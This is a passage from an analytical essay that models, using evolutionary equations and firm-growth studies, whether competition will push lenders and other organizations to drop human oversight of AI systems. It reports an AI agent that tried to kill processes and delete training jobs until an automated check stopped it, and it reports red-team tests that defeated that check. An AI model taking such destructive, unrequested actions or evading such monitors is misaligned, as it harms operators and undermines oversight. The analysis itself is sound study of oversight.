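Suppose the advantage, s(x), depends on x, the share of organizations that have dropped oversight. Because x(1 − x) is positive whenever both types exist, x rises where s(x) is positive, falls where it is negative, and stays constant where it is zero. If s(x) changes from positive to negative as x rises, the two types settle into a stable mixture at the share where s(x) is zero, but if it changes from negative to positive, that share is a tipping point.

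Dropping oversight may pay less once rivals have done it. The first lender to give instant answers wins customers from all the others, but the tenth has nine instant rivals. Meanwhile, borrowers with complicated finances may seek out the few lenders where someone still reads the file. Suppose that s(x) = 0.06 − 0.10x, so that lax lenders start with an advantage of 6 points and would have a disadvantage of 4 if nearly everyone were lax. The advantage disappears at x = 0.6. Whether the industry starts with 5% or 95% of lending without oversight, it moves towards 60%, and so the share dropped never makes the transition from 10% to 90%. (Some oversight can also survive under a constant advantage, if enough organizations bring it back.)

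Cremer and colleagues conclude from experiments on yeast that a replicator equation with naively chosen payoffs can fail to describe what happens, and that researchers have to study what actually determines growth. Budding yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks table sugar down into simpler sugars, about 99% of which drift away to other cells. In experiments by Gore and collaborators, mutants that don't make the enzyme didn't take over. A simple model predicts that they would, since they get sugar without spending resources on the enzyme. Extra sugar helps a hungry cell much more than a well-fed one, so not making the enzyme is the better strategy when most cells make it, but not necessarily when other cells don't make it either.

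An advantage that shrinks but stays positive still leads to full replacement, but more slowly. If s falls steadily from 0.06 when no organization has dropped oversight to 0.01 when all have, the transition takes 148 years. An analyst who measured s at the start and assumed it was constant would have predicted 73 years.

The advantage could also grow with the number of lax rivals. A customer may distrust an instant loan decision while most lenders take three days, but treat a three-day wait as a refusal once instant decisions are common. Suppose that s(x) = −0.05 + 0.20x, which puts the tipping point at x = 0.25. Near that point, the starting share is no longer a minor input. Selection restores oversight if the lax share starts at 24%, but removes it if the share starts at 26%. Even then, the lax share takes about 100 years to reach 90%, because the advantage is tiny at first. Starting from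 30%, it takes 59 years.

Selection can't carry an industry over a tipping point from below. The industry could still cross it if several large lenders dropped oversight in the same year, or if a better AI system raised the whole curve and moved the tipping point down. A rule that kept the share without oversight under 25% would not have to make oversight profitable for everyone, because selection would favour oversight as long as the share stayed below that level.

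The size of the market can matter as well as the mix of lenders. Chevin shows that if two types of microbe grow at different speeds but the environment can support equally large populations of each, the faster type's advantage fades as the population approaches that limit. Lenders might behave similarly if dropping review mainly lets them handle more applications, which is valuable when applicants are queuing but much less so when every lender has spare capacity.

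### An advantage that grows over time

Human review could cost more growth as AI systems get faster. If s varies from year to year, the log-odds rise by the sum of the yearly values, or by their integral in continuous time. Starting the clock when x is 10%, the transition time T is the time that satisfies

∫ s(t) dt = 4.39, from t = 0 to t = T

When s is constant, the condition reduces to T = 4.39/s. It also applies when the advantage depends on x, if one adds up the values that s takes along the way. In years when oversight is an advantage, s is negative. If scandals gave lax lenders a 20-point disadvantage for one year, the log-odds would fall by 0.20, and reversing that fall would take four more years at the usual s of 0.05.

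If s starts at 0.01 and doubles every five years, the transition takes about 30 years instead of 439. But by then s has reached 0.62, and it is hard to see how review could slow growth that much in an industry where it accounts for a small part of costs and delays. If s followed the same path but stopped rising at 0.05, the transition would take 94 years, only 6 more than if s had been 0.05 from the start. In this example the ceiling on s affects the transition time far more than its early growth does, so an exponential trend in AI capability doesn't by itself imply a fast transition.

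The advantage can also gradually rise without any lender growing faster than before. If we count Ash as having kept oversight and Birch and Cedar as having dropped it, Birch and Cedar's combined lending grows by 6.4% in the first year. After ten years it grows by 7.2% a year, because Cedar, which grows faster than Birch, makes up a larger share of it. As Valaška and Boďová point out, a single slope fitted to a period in which s varies summarizes only that period, so extending it into the future is justified only if we have a reason to expect the same values of s.

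### Benefits that rivals share

Human review may benefit lenders that don't pay for it. If it prevents scandals, for example, investors may trust the whole industry more and lend to it at lower rates. But a benefit that every lender shares equally doesn't slow the loss of oversight, because it cancels out of s.

Cremer and colleagues show this with a standard model, the public goods game. Each cooperator gives up c, and everyone receives a benefit proportional to the share of cooperators. A cooperator's payoff is always c lower than a non-cooperator's, whatever that share is, so the cooperators die out. Suppose that reviewing lowers a lender's growth by 3 percentage points, and that full review across the industry would add 10 points to every lender's growth. Once no lender reviews, they all grow 7 points more slowly than when they all reviewed. But s stays at 0.03 throughout, so the transition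 takes 146 years, the same as it would without the shared benefit.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar conflict in a model of how people use AI. A person can use no AI, use it as a complement by asking for suggestions but still doing the work, or use it as a substitute that does most of the work. The payoff is the person's skill. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person and usually falls short. AI reduces the average shortfall but also makes people's results more alike, and substitution has the stronger effect on both. In one of the main simulations, complementary use cuts the shortfall by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while substitution cuts both by 50%.

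Zhong and colleagues estimated the average payoffs by simulation and put them into a replicator equation with three types. Both ways of using AI beat using none. But if a few substitutive users appear among complementary users, they spread until they take over. Changing the learning parameters altered the speed but not the outcome.

The population nevertheless ends up less skilled. Zhong and colleagues simulated two populations, one starting with 10% complementary users and the other with 10% substitute users. The population with substitute users was ahead at first, but the other overtook it after 18 generations. Complementary users' results vary more, so more of them are exceptional, and the next generation copies the people who achieved those. In a single mixed population, though, substitute users copy the same exceptional people as everyone else, so the benefit of variety raises all payoffs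 equally and cancels out of the difference between the two groups, as investors' trust does for the lenders.

Dividing the population into groups can change the outcome, because much of the benefit then stays with the people who produce it. Zhong and colleagues split 1,000 simulated people into three groups: one that began without AI, one with some complementary users and one with some substitute users. Substitution won when the groups had no boundaries. But when people adopted strategies mostly from their own group, the complementary group pulled ahead before substitution could invade it, and the other groups then copied its strategy.

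It is unclear how strong the group boundaries must be for complementary use to win. In one simulation it won when 85% of encounters were within the group, but a wider set of runs put the threshold above 90%. The settings printed for the 85% case also give both strategies the same average reduction in copying error, which would remove the individual advantage of substitution that the model is meant to include.

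These results don't give a value of s for oversight. The payoffs are simulated and concern individuals' skills, not firms' oversight. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical validation. Substitution is different from dropping oversight, since a person can let AI write a whole report and still check it before it goes out. The model does show that a practice can lose within every mixed group and still spread overall, if groups that have more of it do well enough compared with the others.

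Cremer and colleagues derive a condition for this from the two-level Price equation. The growth advantage of groups with more cooperation, multiplied by the variance between groups and divided by the average variance within them, must exceed the growth disadvantage of cooperating within a group. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of lending, oversight covers 80% of lending in one and 20% in the other, and lenders with oversight grow 5 points a year slower than domestic rivals without it. The variance between the countries is 0.09 and the variance within each is 0.16. The overall share of lending under oversight then rises only if a country with full oversight would outgrow a country with none by more than 8.9 points a year. If the shares were 95% and 5%, the threshold would be only 1.2 points. It would rise, however, as lax lenders gained share inside the stricter country and made the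 two countries more alike.

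## What dropping oversight is worth in growth

The replicator equation needs a value for s, the yearly growth advantage of organizations that have dropped oversight. The direct way to get one would be to compare the growth of similar organizations with and without human review. Failing that, we can build s from three quantities that researchers have partly measured:

s = φ × (g − ℓ)

Here g is the proportional gain in productivity (output per dollar spent) from dropping review. The loss ℓ is the expected yearly cost, on the same scale, of the errors that reviewers would have caught. The response φ is a firm's extra yearly growth per unit of productivity advantage. If dropping review raises productivity by 5%, the extra errors cost 1%, and each 1% of advantage adds 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth, then s is 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

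An error that closes a firm lowers s directly rather than through φ. If dropping review adds one percentage point to a lender's yearly risk of closure, s falls by about 0.01, which would more than cancel the advantage in this example.

### What firms gain by skipping review

The most detailed evidence on g comes from software development, where companies keep records of every change to their code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the developer for permission before it acts. In *auto mode*, a second AI system instead checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, it returns to manual approval.

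According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes that developers submit to be merged into the main program. There are several reasons not to set g at 0.25 based on this figure.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Auto mode was not yet the default when Anthropic published the figure, so the people using it had chosen it, and they may already have been the most productive users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI tools at a software company had been producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted the tools. Anthropic was also promoting the feature, so it had a reason to choose a flattering number.

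Many auto mode users may not have dropped oversight. Anthropic names Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro as customers that let the agent run unattended and then have engineers review the finished pull requests. If merging the code is the consequential action, their oversight level hasn't changed, because they still approve the result even though they no longer approve the steps.

A 25% increase in code does not imply a 25% increase in profit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on developers who use AI coding tools. They found that projects and releases grew less than commits, the individual changes that developers save. They also found more new applications in software marketplaces, but no corresponding rise in their use. *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), an MIT Sloan article, reports their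 figures as a rise of up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases. If the gain from auto mode shrank in the same proportion, 25% more pull requests would mean about 4% more releases. This is only a rough estimate, because Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied the use of AI rather than the removal of approvals.

He and colleagues also studied AI use, but their case shows what happens to review when output grows. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed the general trend using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started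 using AI and kept rising with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month.

By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Yet developers didn't have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before.

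We can't estimate g from this case, because the company adopted AI and cut back on reviews over the same period. By Amdahl's law, though, g should rise as AI speeds up the rest of the work. The company may also be an extreme case, since it put no limits on spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound for the industry. Even at this company, there were almost no gains in the oldest parts of the code.

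### What reviewers catch

The loss ℓ depends on how many errors the AI system makes, what share of them reviewers would have caught, and how much loss each uncaught error causes. To test what share reviewers catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's ordinary requests for permission.

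The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that already had the automated check would have gained almost nothing by also asking people who paid as little attention as these testers did.

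The testers may have been less careful than people at work, because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. This supports the test result, but it is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures exclude sessions that weren't flagged.

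Both comparisons concern a stream of small requests, and people seem to look harder at larger ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action but 39% of the agent's plans. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, but the gap suggests that they do read plans. The oversight level includes only consequential actions, so the catch rate for routine prompts is probably a poor guide to the catch rate for those actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. When Apollo Research tested the automated check on examples designed to defeat it, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had improved it.

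The invented bank from earlier, which spends $1 million a year to review 100,000 loan decisions, shows how much the catch rate matters. Suppose its total costs are $50 million, so g is about 0.02, and the AI system makes 100 mistakes a year in these decisions, each costing $20,000. The mistakes would cost $2 million a year if nobody caught any.

| What the bank does | Share of mistakes its officers had caught | ℓ | g − ℓ |
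|---|---|---|---|
| Drops review, no replacement | 13.6% | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Drops review, no replacement | 60% | 0.024 | −0.004 |
| Replaces officers with a check that catches 89% | 13.6% | −0.030 | 0.050 |

The rates of 13.6% and 89% are borrowed from the coding test for illustration, and the last row ignores the cost of the automated check. Dropping review loses money when officers are careful but saves money when they are inattentive. Replacing inattentive officers with a good automated check saves even more, because losses from mistakes also fall. So the oversight level can fall without reducing safety, and the competitive pressure to drop human review is strongest in those cases.

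Rare disasters make ℓ hard to observe. During one long session inside Anthropic, an AI agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and to make deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips, but an automated check stopped it. If unreviewed AI gives a firm a 1% chance each year of losing half a year's output, this adds 0.005 to ℓ, but in a typical year 99 out of 100 such firms would suffer no loss. Anyone who compared lax and strict firms over two or three quiet years would probably overestimate the advantage of being lax.

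### Do more productive firms grow faster?

A lender that saves money by dropping review can offer lower rates and attract more borrowers, or keep its rates and invest the extra profit in expansion. Many economic models of industries assume that productive firms gain market share in one of these ways, and some describe the change in share with a replicator equation.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries between 2000 and 2007. It measured productivity as value added (revenue minus all costs except labour) per employee, and growth as the change in inflation-adjusted sales. It left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and its American firms were all publicly traded.

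They first split each industry's productivity growth into two parts, one from firms becoming more productive and one from employment shifting between firms. This is almost the same as the Price equation's split into transmission and selection, with productivity as the trait and employment as the measure of activity. The only difference is that they average each firm's figures over the two years being compared, which divides the overlap equally between the two parts.

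| Country | Firms | Share of productivity growth from shifts between firms | Share of variance in sales growth explained by productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

The percentages are medians across industries. In the typical industry, nearly all of the productivity growth came from firms changing how they worked, and very little from productive firms displacing unproductive ones. The negative figure for Germany means that employment moved slightly towards less productive firms. No industry had consistently strong selection across the four countries. In textiles, for example, shifts between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France, but their contribution was negative in the other three countries. These figures leave out the effects of start-ups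 and closures, because the data didn't distinguish firms that had closed from firms with missing records.

The last column comes from regressions that predict a firm's sales growth from its productivity. Dosi and colleagues take the low percentages as a sign that market selection is weak. For calculating s, though, the slope matters more than the share of variance explained. An individual lender's growth may depend mostly on luck and management, but luck largely averages out across thousands of lenders. A small, lasting advantage would change the industry even if it explained only 1% of the differences in growth.

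### A one-time gain or a lasting advantage

The slopes are a bigger problem for the competitive argument. Dosi and colleagues included each firm's productivity in both the current year and the year before, and in the median industry the coefficients were about 0.2 and −0.2, respectively.

Suppose a lender drops review and becomes permanently 5% more productive. In the first year, its growth is 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point higher than it would have been. In the second year, its current productivity again adds 1 point, but its productivity in the previous year subtracts 1 point, so growth returns to normal. The lender ends up about 1% larger than it would otherwise have been, but it no longer grows faster than rivals that kept review, even though it is still 5% more productive than they are.

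To include this in the formula, let Gₜ be the net productivity advantage, g − ℓ, in year t, and let b₀ and b₁ be the coefficients on current and previous productivity. Then

sₜ = b₀Gₜ + b₁Gₜ₋₁ = φGₜ + κ(Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁)

where φ = b₀ + b₁ and κ = −b₁. The first term is the growth that a firm gets every year from being more productive than its rivals. The second is the growth that it gets once, when its advantage increases. A replicator equation with a constant s needs φ to be positive, but in these data φ is close to zero and κ is about 0.2. When Dosi and colleagues separated the two effects, differences in the level of productivity explained almost none of the variance in growth, and changes in productivity explained nearly all of what productivity could explain.

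If φ is exactly zero, the yearly values of s add up to κ times the total advantage, no matter how long the firms compete. The regressions use the logarithm of productivity, so a 25% gain counts as ln 1.25, or 0.223. With κ at 0.2, that gain would raise the log-odds by a total of 0.2 × 0.223 = 0.045, which would increase the share without oversight from 10% to 10.4%. If lax firms became twice as productive as strict ones, the share would rise from 10% to 11.3% and stay there.

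Lax firms would then keep their advantage only if the productivity gap kept widening, for example because AI gets faster every year while human reviewers don't. But with κ at 0.2, keeping s at 0.05 would require lax firms' productivity to rise 28% a year relative to that of strict firms. After ten years, lax firms would be 12 times as productive as strict ones.

These coefficients may be biased, though not all the possible biases run in the same direction. A firm that wins a large order sells more and, if it keeps the same staff, also has more value added per employee. Its growth and measured productivity then rise together without any improvement in how it works. This could produce much of the 0.2, and the opposite signs as well, in which case a saving from dropping review would affect growth less than the coefficients suggest. Dosi and colleagues likewise expect that factors missing from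 their regressions would, if anything, make productivity look more important than it is.

But they also suggest that selection may be stronger than it looks, because an industry contains several separate markets. A Fiat 500 doesn't compete with an Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari, so comparing the productivity of all carmakers could hide strong selection among direct rivals. In lending, a bank for wealthy families may be much more productive than an online lender without taking any customers from it. If so, φ could be well above zero among lenders that compete for the same borrowers.

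Selection might also take more than a year or two to have an effect. Dosi and colleagues checked this by averaging productivity and growth over periods of three or four years. Productivity then explained about 10% of the variance in growth in France and the United Kingdom, and about 15% in Germany and the United States, so the relationship wasn't much stronger over these longer periods.

### Other countries and younger firms

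An earlier study used narrower industries, which should reduce the problem of comparing firms that aren't rivals. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, examined French and Italian manufacturers from around 1990 to 2004. More productive firms grew faster in almost every industry, but the researchers report that productivity explained less than 5% of the variance in growth, and usually less than 3%.

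Those percentages may be too low. Bottazzi and colleagues scale their index down because they treat it as a fraction of the variance that the whole model explains. By their formula, however, the index already seems to be a share of the total variance. It averages about 12% in both countries, which is closer to the 14–19% in the later study, which also counted the effect of firms' long-run average productivity. The conclusion about lasting advantages doesn't depend on which reading is right. When Bottazzi and colleagues averaged their figures over four or five years, they could no longer distinguish the effect of productivity on growth from zero in about half of the industries.

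On the same index, productivity scored about 35% in Italy and 42% in France as an explanation of profit margins, but profit margins scored only 10% and 7% as an explanation of growth. More productive firms made more money but mostly didn't use it to outgrow their rivals. A lender that saves $1 million by dropping review may pay it to its shareholders. Selection would then hardly change the share dropped, although the profits would give other lenders a reason to drop review too.

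Selection might be harsher for new firms, which have few reserves. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed 863 American businesses founded in 2004 until 2011. Productivity explained 19–21% of the variance in their growth, while profitability explained only about 1.4%. Again, almost all of productivity's effect came from changes in productivity rather than its level.

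Their regression comparing different firms gives coefficients of 0.390 and −0.361, so κ is 0.36 and φ is 0.029, with a 95% range from just below zero to 0.06. Their regression comparing each firm only with itself over time gives a φ of −0.016, with a wider range that also includes zero. If φ is 0.029, a lasting productivity gain of 25% gives an s of 0.029 × 0.223 = 0.0065, or about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. For s to reach 0.05, firms without oversight would have to be 5.6 times as productive as firms with it.

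Productivity also affected which start-ups survived. Of the least productive fifth, 7.3% closed in the following year, compared with 4.6% of the most productive fifth. But the two groups probably differed greatly in productivity. If productivity varied as much among these start-ups as among the American manufacturers in the 2015 study, and its logarithm followed a bell curve, the top fifth would have been more than four times as productive as the bottom fifth. On those assumptions, a 25% gain in productivity would lower the yearly risk of closure by about 0.4 percentage points. A small increase in disasters caused by unreviewed AI would offset that reduction.

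The pattern also appears in China. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri cite a study of Chinese manufacturers between 1998 and 2007 in which productivity explained 15–20% of the variance in growth, and changes in productivity again mattered more than its level. Heinrich, Yang and Dai (2020), in *Levels of structural change*, tested well-known correlations, such as the tendency of output and productivity to grow together, on Chinese data from 1998 to 2014. The correlations mostly held between sectors, but many disappeared between firms. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate φ from the expansion of industries with rapidly improving productivity and then apply it to competition between lenders.

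In Canada, higher productivity may even go with slower growth past a certain point. Using corporate tax records, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) found in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* that firms in the middle of the productivity range expanded their fixed assets fastest. Dropping review might therefore help an unproductive lender expand but do nothing for one that is already highly productive. However, the study measured growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, and a lender that relies on AI could take on many more customers without buying many of these.

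### Could AI make competition harsher?

Kulveit and colleagues expect strict oversight to put companies at a possibly fatal disadvantage. Ordinary competition would create such a disadvantage only if either the productivity gap or the effect of that gap on growth were much larger than in these studies.

A larger gap might not be enough by itself. Among the British manufacturers in the 2015 study, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was typically more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below. Less productive firms stay in business despite gaps of that size, so the gain from skipping review would have to be very large to stand out among the existing differences.

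The better argument is that AI could raise φ by removing the obstacles that stop productive firms from growing. A lender that wants to double its business today has to hire and train people, and firms often become less efficient when they expand quickly. If AI systems did the work, the lender could double its capacity within days by buying more computing power, but if people still reviewed every decision, it would also need twice as many loan officers. Dropping oversight would then remove the last limit on how fast the firm can expand, which could matter far more than the money it saves. He and colleagues observed a mild version of this when the company's output outgrew its reviewers and automated review took over much of their work.

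Some of the older evidence also suggests that selection is stronger under conditions that AI might create. Among the start-ups, changes in productivity explained 20% of the variance in growth in less concentrated industries and 17% in more concentrated ones. In the 2015 study, shifts between firms accounted for a larger part of productivity growth among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger ones in 18 of 20 comparable British industries and 10 of 11 American ones. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri cite research that finds more reallocation in services than in manufacturing, and Austrian evidence that market share moves less readily where entry requires large investments that a firm can't recover. If AI lets many small firms enter lending or software cheaply, market share could move faster than it did among the manufacturers.

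Changes in productivity, though, explained less of the variance in growth among high-tech start-ups (11%) than among other start-ups (20%). Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri suggest that new products may matter more than efficiency in technology-intensive industries, and that investors may fund promising firms until their products are ready. They also cite evidence that the link between productivity and growth has weakened since the early 2000s, especially for young high-tech firms. And if AI leads to more applications but not more use of them, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, then software companies are short of customers rather than code. Competition for customers may well increase, but a company won't necessarily win them by skipping review to produce more software.

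The data on European and American firms end between 2004 and 2011, before any of them could use AI agents, so they can't rule out a much higher φ in the future. If the response of 0.2 came every year instead of once, a lasting gain of 25% would give an s of 0.045, about seven times the value implied by the start-ups.

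## How far organizational practices persist and are inherited

The faster growth of organizations with less human oversight changes an industry only if those organizations keep operating that way. If a lender drops human review, takes customers from its rivals for a year and then brings review back, the business it won is under human oversight again. The speed of the transition therefore depends on how long organizations keep the practices they adopt and how reliably the new organizations that grow out of them inherit those practices.

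### Two kinds of heritability

For organizations, the heritability of a practice can mean two things. *Persistence* compares an organization with itself. If we plot each lender's oversight level next year (z′) against its level this year (z), the slope of the best-fitting line is

h = Cov(z, z′)/Var(z)

*Resemblance* compares a parent firm with its offspring, so the horizontal axis shows the parent's oversight level and the vertical axis shows the level of its spin-off, branch or franchise. In most industries, persistence matters more than resemblance from one year to the next. For example, if newcomers hold 3% of lending at the end of the year, resemblance affects only that 3%.

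A value of h means little without its time interval. If the differences between lenders shrink by a tenth each year, h is 0.9 over one year but 0.59 over five. The value can also be high when oversight has changed. If every lender cut its oversight level by 0.10, h would be exactly 1, because the differences between lenders would stay the same.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use heritability to predict the result of selection:

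response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the chosen parents' average minus the whole herd's average. If a farmer breeds only from cows that give 10 litres of milk a week more than the herd's average, and the heritability is 0.3, the daughters should give 3 litres a week more than the old average. For lenders, the selection differential is the selection term of the Price equation, Cov(w, z)/w̄, because growth determines each lender's weight in the next year's average.

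The breeder's equation is the special case of Frank's alternative split in which the term for the average change in oversight level, E(Δz), is zero. Dropping this term is reasonable for cows, whose daughters would on average match their mothers if the farmer didn't select. It is reasonable for lenders only if some tighten their rules about as much as others relax them. For Ash, Birch and Cedar, the three invented lenders, the breeder's equation predicts that average oversight will fall by 0.010, but it fell by 0.075 because two of the lenders relaxed their rules and none tightened them.

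The effect of selection also depends on what lenders revert to. Suppose the selection differential is −0.01 every year and h is 0.9. If unusual lenders drift towards the industry's current average, average oversight falls by 0.009 a year for as long as selection continues. But if a regulator pulls every lender a tenth of the way back to a fixed standard each year, average oversight settles 0.09 below that standard.

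### When organizations bring oversight back

The replicator equation can include reversion too. If organizations that have dropped oversight restore it at a constant yearly rate r, then

dx/dt = s x(1 − x) − r x = x[s(1 − x) − r]

The share dropped stops changing when the bracket is zero, which happens at

x* = 1 − r/s

With s = 0.05 and r = 0.02, the share levels off at 60%, so it never reaches 90%. Going from 10% to 50% takes 107 years, compared with 44 when r = 0. The share can pass 90% only if r is less than a tenth of s.

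If r is at least as large as s, the bracket is negative at every positive share, so selection can't spread the practice, whatever its initial share. Lax lenders still outgrow strict ones, but they restore oversight at least as fast as their extra growth would raise their share. An infection dies out for the same reason if people recover faster than they pass it on.

This threshold is low when the growth advantage is small. The American start-up data implied an s of about 0.0065 for a lasting productivity gain of 25%. At that value, selection fails if one lax lender in 150 restores review each year. A scandal every twenty years would have the same effect if it led 15% of lax lenders to restore review.

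### Copying errors that lean one way

The threshold disappears if strict organizations also lose oversight for reasons other than being outgrown. Let u be the *drift rate*, the yearly rate at which organizations that kept oversight drop it through error, neglect or staff turnover. Then

dx/dt = s x(1 − x) − r x + u(1 − x)

When no organization has dropped oversight, the share that has dropped it now rises at the rate u, so the practice of dropping oversight can't die out. The examples below all use s = 0.05.

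| Reversion rate r | Drift rate u | Share dropped in the long run | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 44 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 60% | 107 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0% | never |
| 0 | 0.02 | 100% | 17 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 74% | 23 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 40% | never |

Drift matters most at the beginning, when selection has little effect because few organizations are lax. With a drift rate of 0.02 and no reversion, the share of lax organizations rises from 1% to 10% in about 4 years instead of 48.

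Growth can cause drift. Suppose strict lenders grow by 10% a year, entirely by opening branches, and one new branch in five fails to copy its parent's review process. Each year, new branches then add unreviewed lending equal to 2% of the strict lenders' business, a drift rate of 0.02.

The breeder's equation assumes that copying errors cancel out, so poor copying always slows evolution in that equation. With a yes-or-no practice such as human oversight, the errors may not cancel out. If a fraction r of lenders without oversight restore it during a year and a fraction u of those with it drop it, the heritability is 1 − r − u. A heritability of 0.9 could therefore mean that a tenth of the lenders without oversight restored it, or that a tenth of those with oversight dropped it. If 10% of lenders start without oversight and there is no selection, that share would fall to about 5.3% within six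 years in the first case and rise above 50% in the second. Reports of heritability for oversight should include both rates.

Errors may reduce oversight more often than they increase it, because a new branch manager can easily omit a review that nobody explained to her but is unlikely to introduce one by accident.

### How long practices lasted in Indian textile mills

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomized experiment in India that gives some of the best evidence on persistence. Starting in 2008, consultants assessed 20 weaving plants near Mumbai belonging to 17 family-owned firms. Every plant received a month of diagnosis and advice on 38 practices, such as recording defects, servicing machines and holding daily meetings about output. Plants in 11 randomly chosen firms also received four months of help in adopting the practices. The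 researchers stopped observing the plants in 2011 and returned in January 2017 with the same consulting firm.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with advice and help | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Plants with advice only | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The plants that had help lost 40% of their gain, and the others lost 66%. Bloom and colleagues convert these losses to 6% and 13% a year by spreading them over eight years. But the last two measurements were only about six years apart, so the rates are closer to 8% and 16%. In the journal version, published in 2020 under the same title, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues report that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they adopted. That is more than 40%, probably because it leaves out the few practices that plants added after 2011.

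The difference between the two groups shrank from 0.20 to 0.14, which implies a heritability of 0.70 over six years, or about 0.94 a year. In a regression that adjusts for the 2008 scores, the difference barely changed, which would make the yearly heritability about 0.99. So the differences between plants mostly persisted even though both groups were abandoning practices. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few plants.

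Across all the firms' plants, including some where the consultants hadn't worked, managers dropped 12.4% of the 38 practices after 2011 and added only 4.1%. The plants had been using about half of the practices in 2011, so they lost roughly a quarter of those they had and took up about 8% of those they lacked, or about 5% and 1.7% a year. If lenders lost and restored human review at those rates, the share that had dropped it would rise from 10% to 50% in about 14 years without any selection. Selection alone, with an s of 0.0065, would take 338 years.

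Lenders may well keep human review longer than the mills kept practices that outsiders had introduced. The mills were more likely to keep practices that had been common before the experiment, and many lenders had loan officers reading files long before they had AI. The reasons the mills dropped practices may apply to lenders better than the rates at which they dropped them. In the plants that had help, managers and directors attributed more than half of the dropped practices to the arrival of a new plant manager. Others lapsed because the directors had less time or the firm decided they weren't worth the effort of keeping up. A bank could similarly lose careful review because its head of credit retired, even without pressure from rivals.

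### Survey error that looks like change

The consultants in India knew the plants and interviewed their managers in detail, but most data on practices come from questionnaires, and two people can give different answers about the same workplace. For *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on a compulsory survey of about 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015, with 16 questions about monitoring, targets and incentives. Because of a mailing error in the first round, two different people answered for about 500 of the plants. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.55, so about 45% of the variation in scores was measurement error.

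Errors of this size make practices look much less persistent than they are. If the true heritability over five years were 0.90, the survey would show about 0.49. A researcher who took that at face value would conclude that differences between plants shrink by 13% a year, when the true figure is 2%. (Duplicate answers make it possible to correct for this.)

With yes-or-no answers, survey errors can look like reversion even when no organization has changed. Suppose that 10% of lenders have dropped oversight, none ever changes, and each survey records a random 5% of lenders wrongly. Of the lenders recorded as lax in the first survey, 34% would appear as strict in the second, most of whom were strict all along. With s at 0.05, the apparent reversion rate would be far above the threshold, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that selection couldn't spread the practice.

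Random error doesn't bias the selection differential in this way, because errors unrelated to growth leave the covariance between growth and the score unchanged on average. In the American survey, plants that scored one standard deviation higher in 2010 had about 7% faster employment growth over the next five years. Multiplying the slope of growth on the score (0.41) by the variance of the score (0.030) gives a selection differential of roughly 0.012 over five years, on a scale from 0 to 1. The response would be 0.011 with a heritability of 0.90, but 0.006 with the uncorrected heritability of 0.49.

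Selection on these practices was slow and favoured more monitoring. The questions were about tracking production, not approving an AI system's actions, and Bloom and colleagues don't claim that the practices caused the growth. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of checking holds a firm back.

### Branches, spin-offs and franchises

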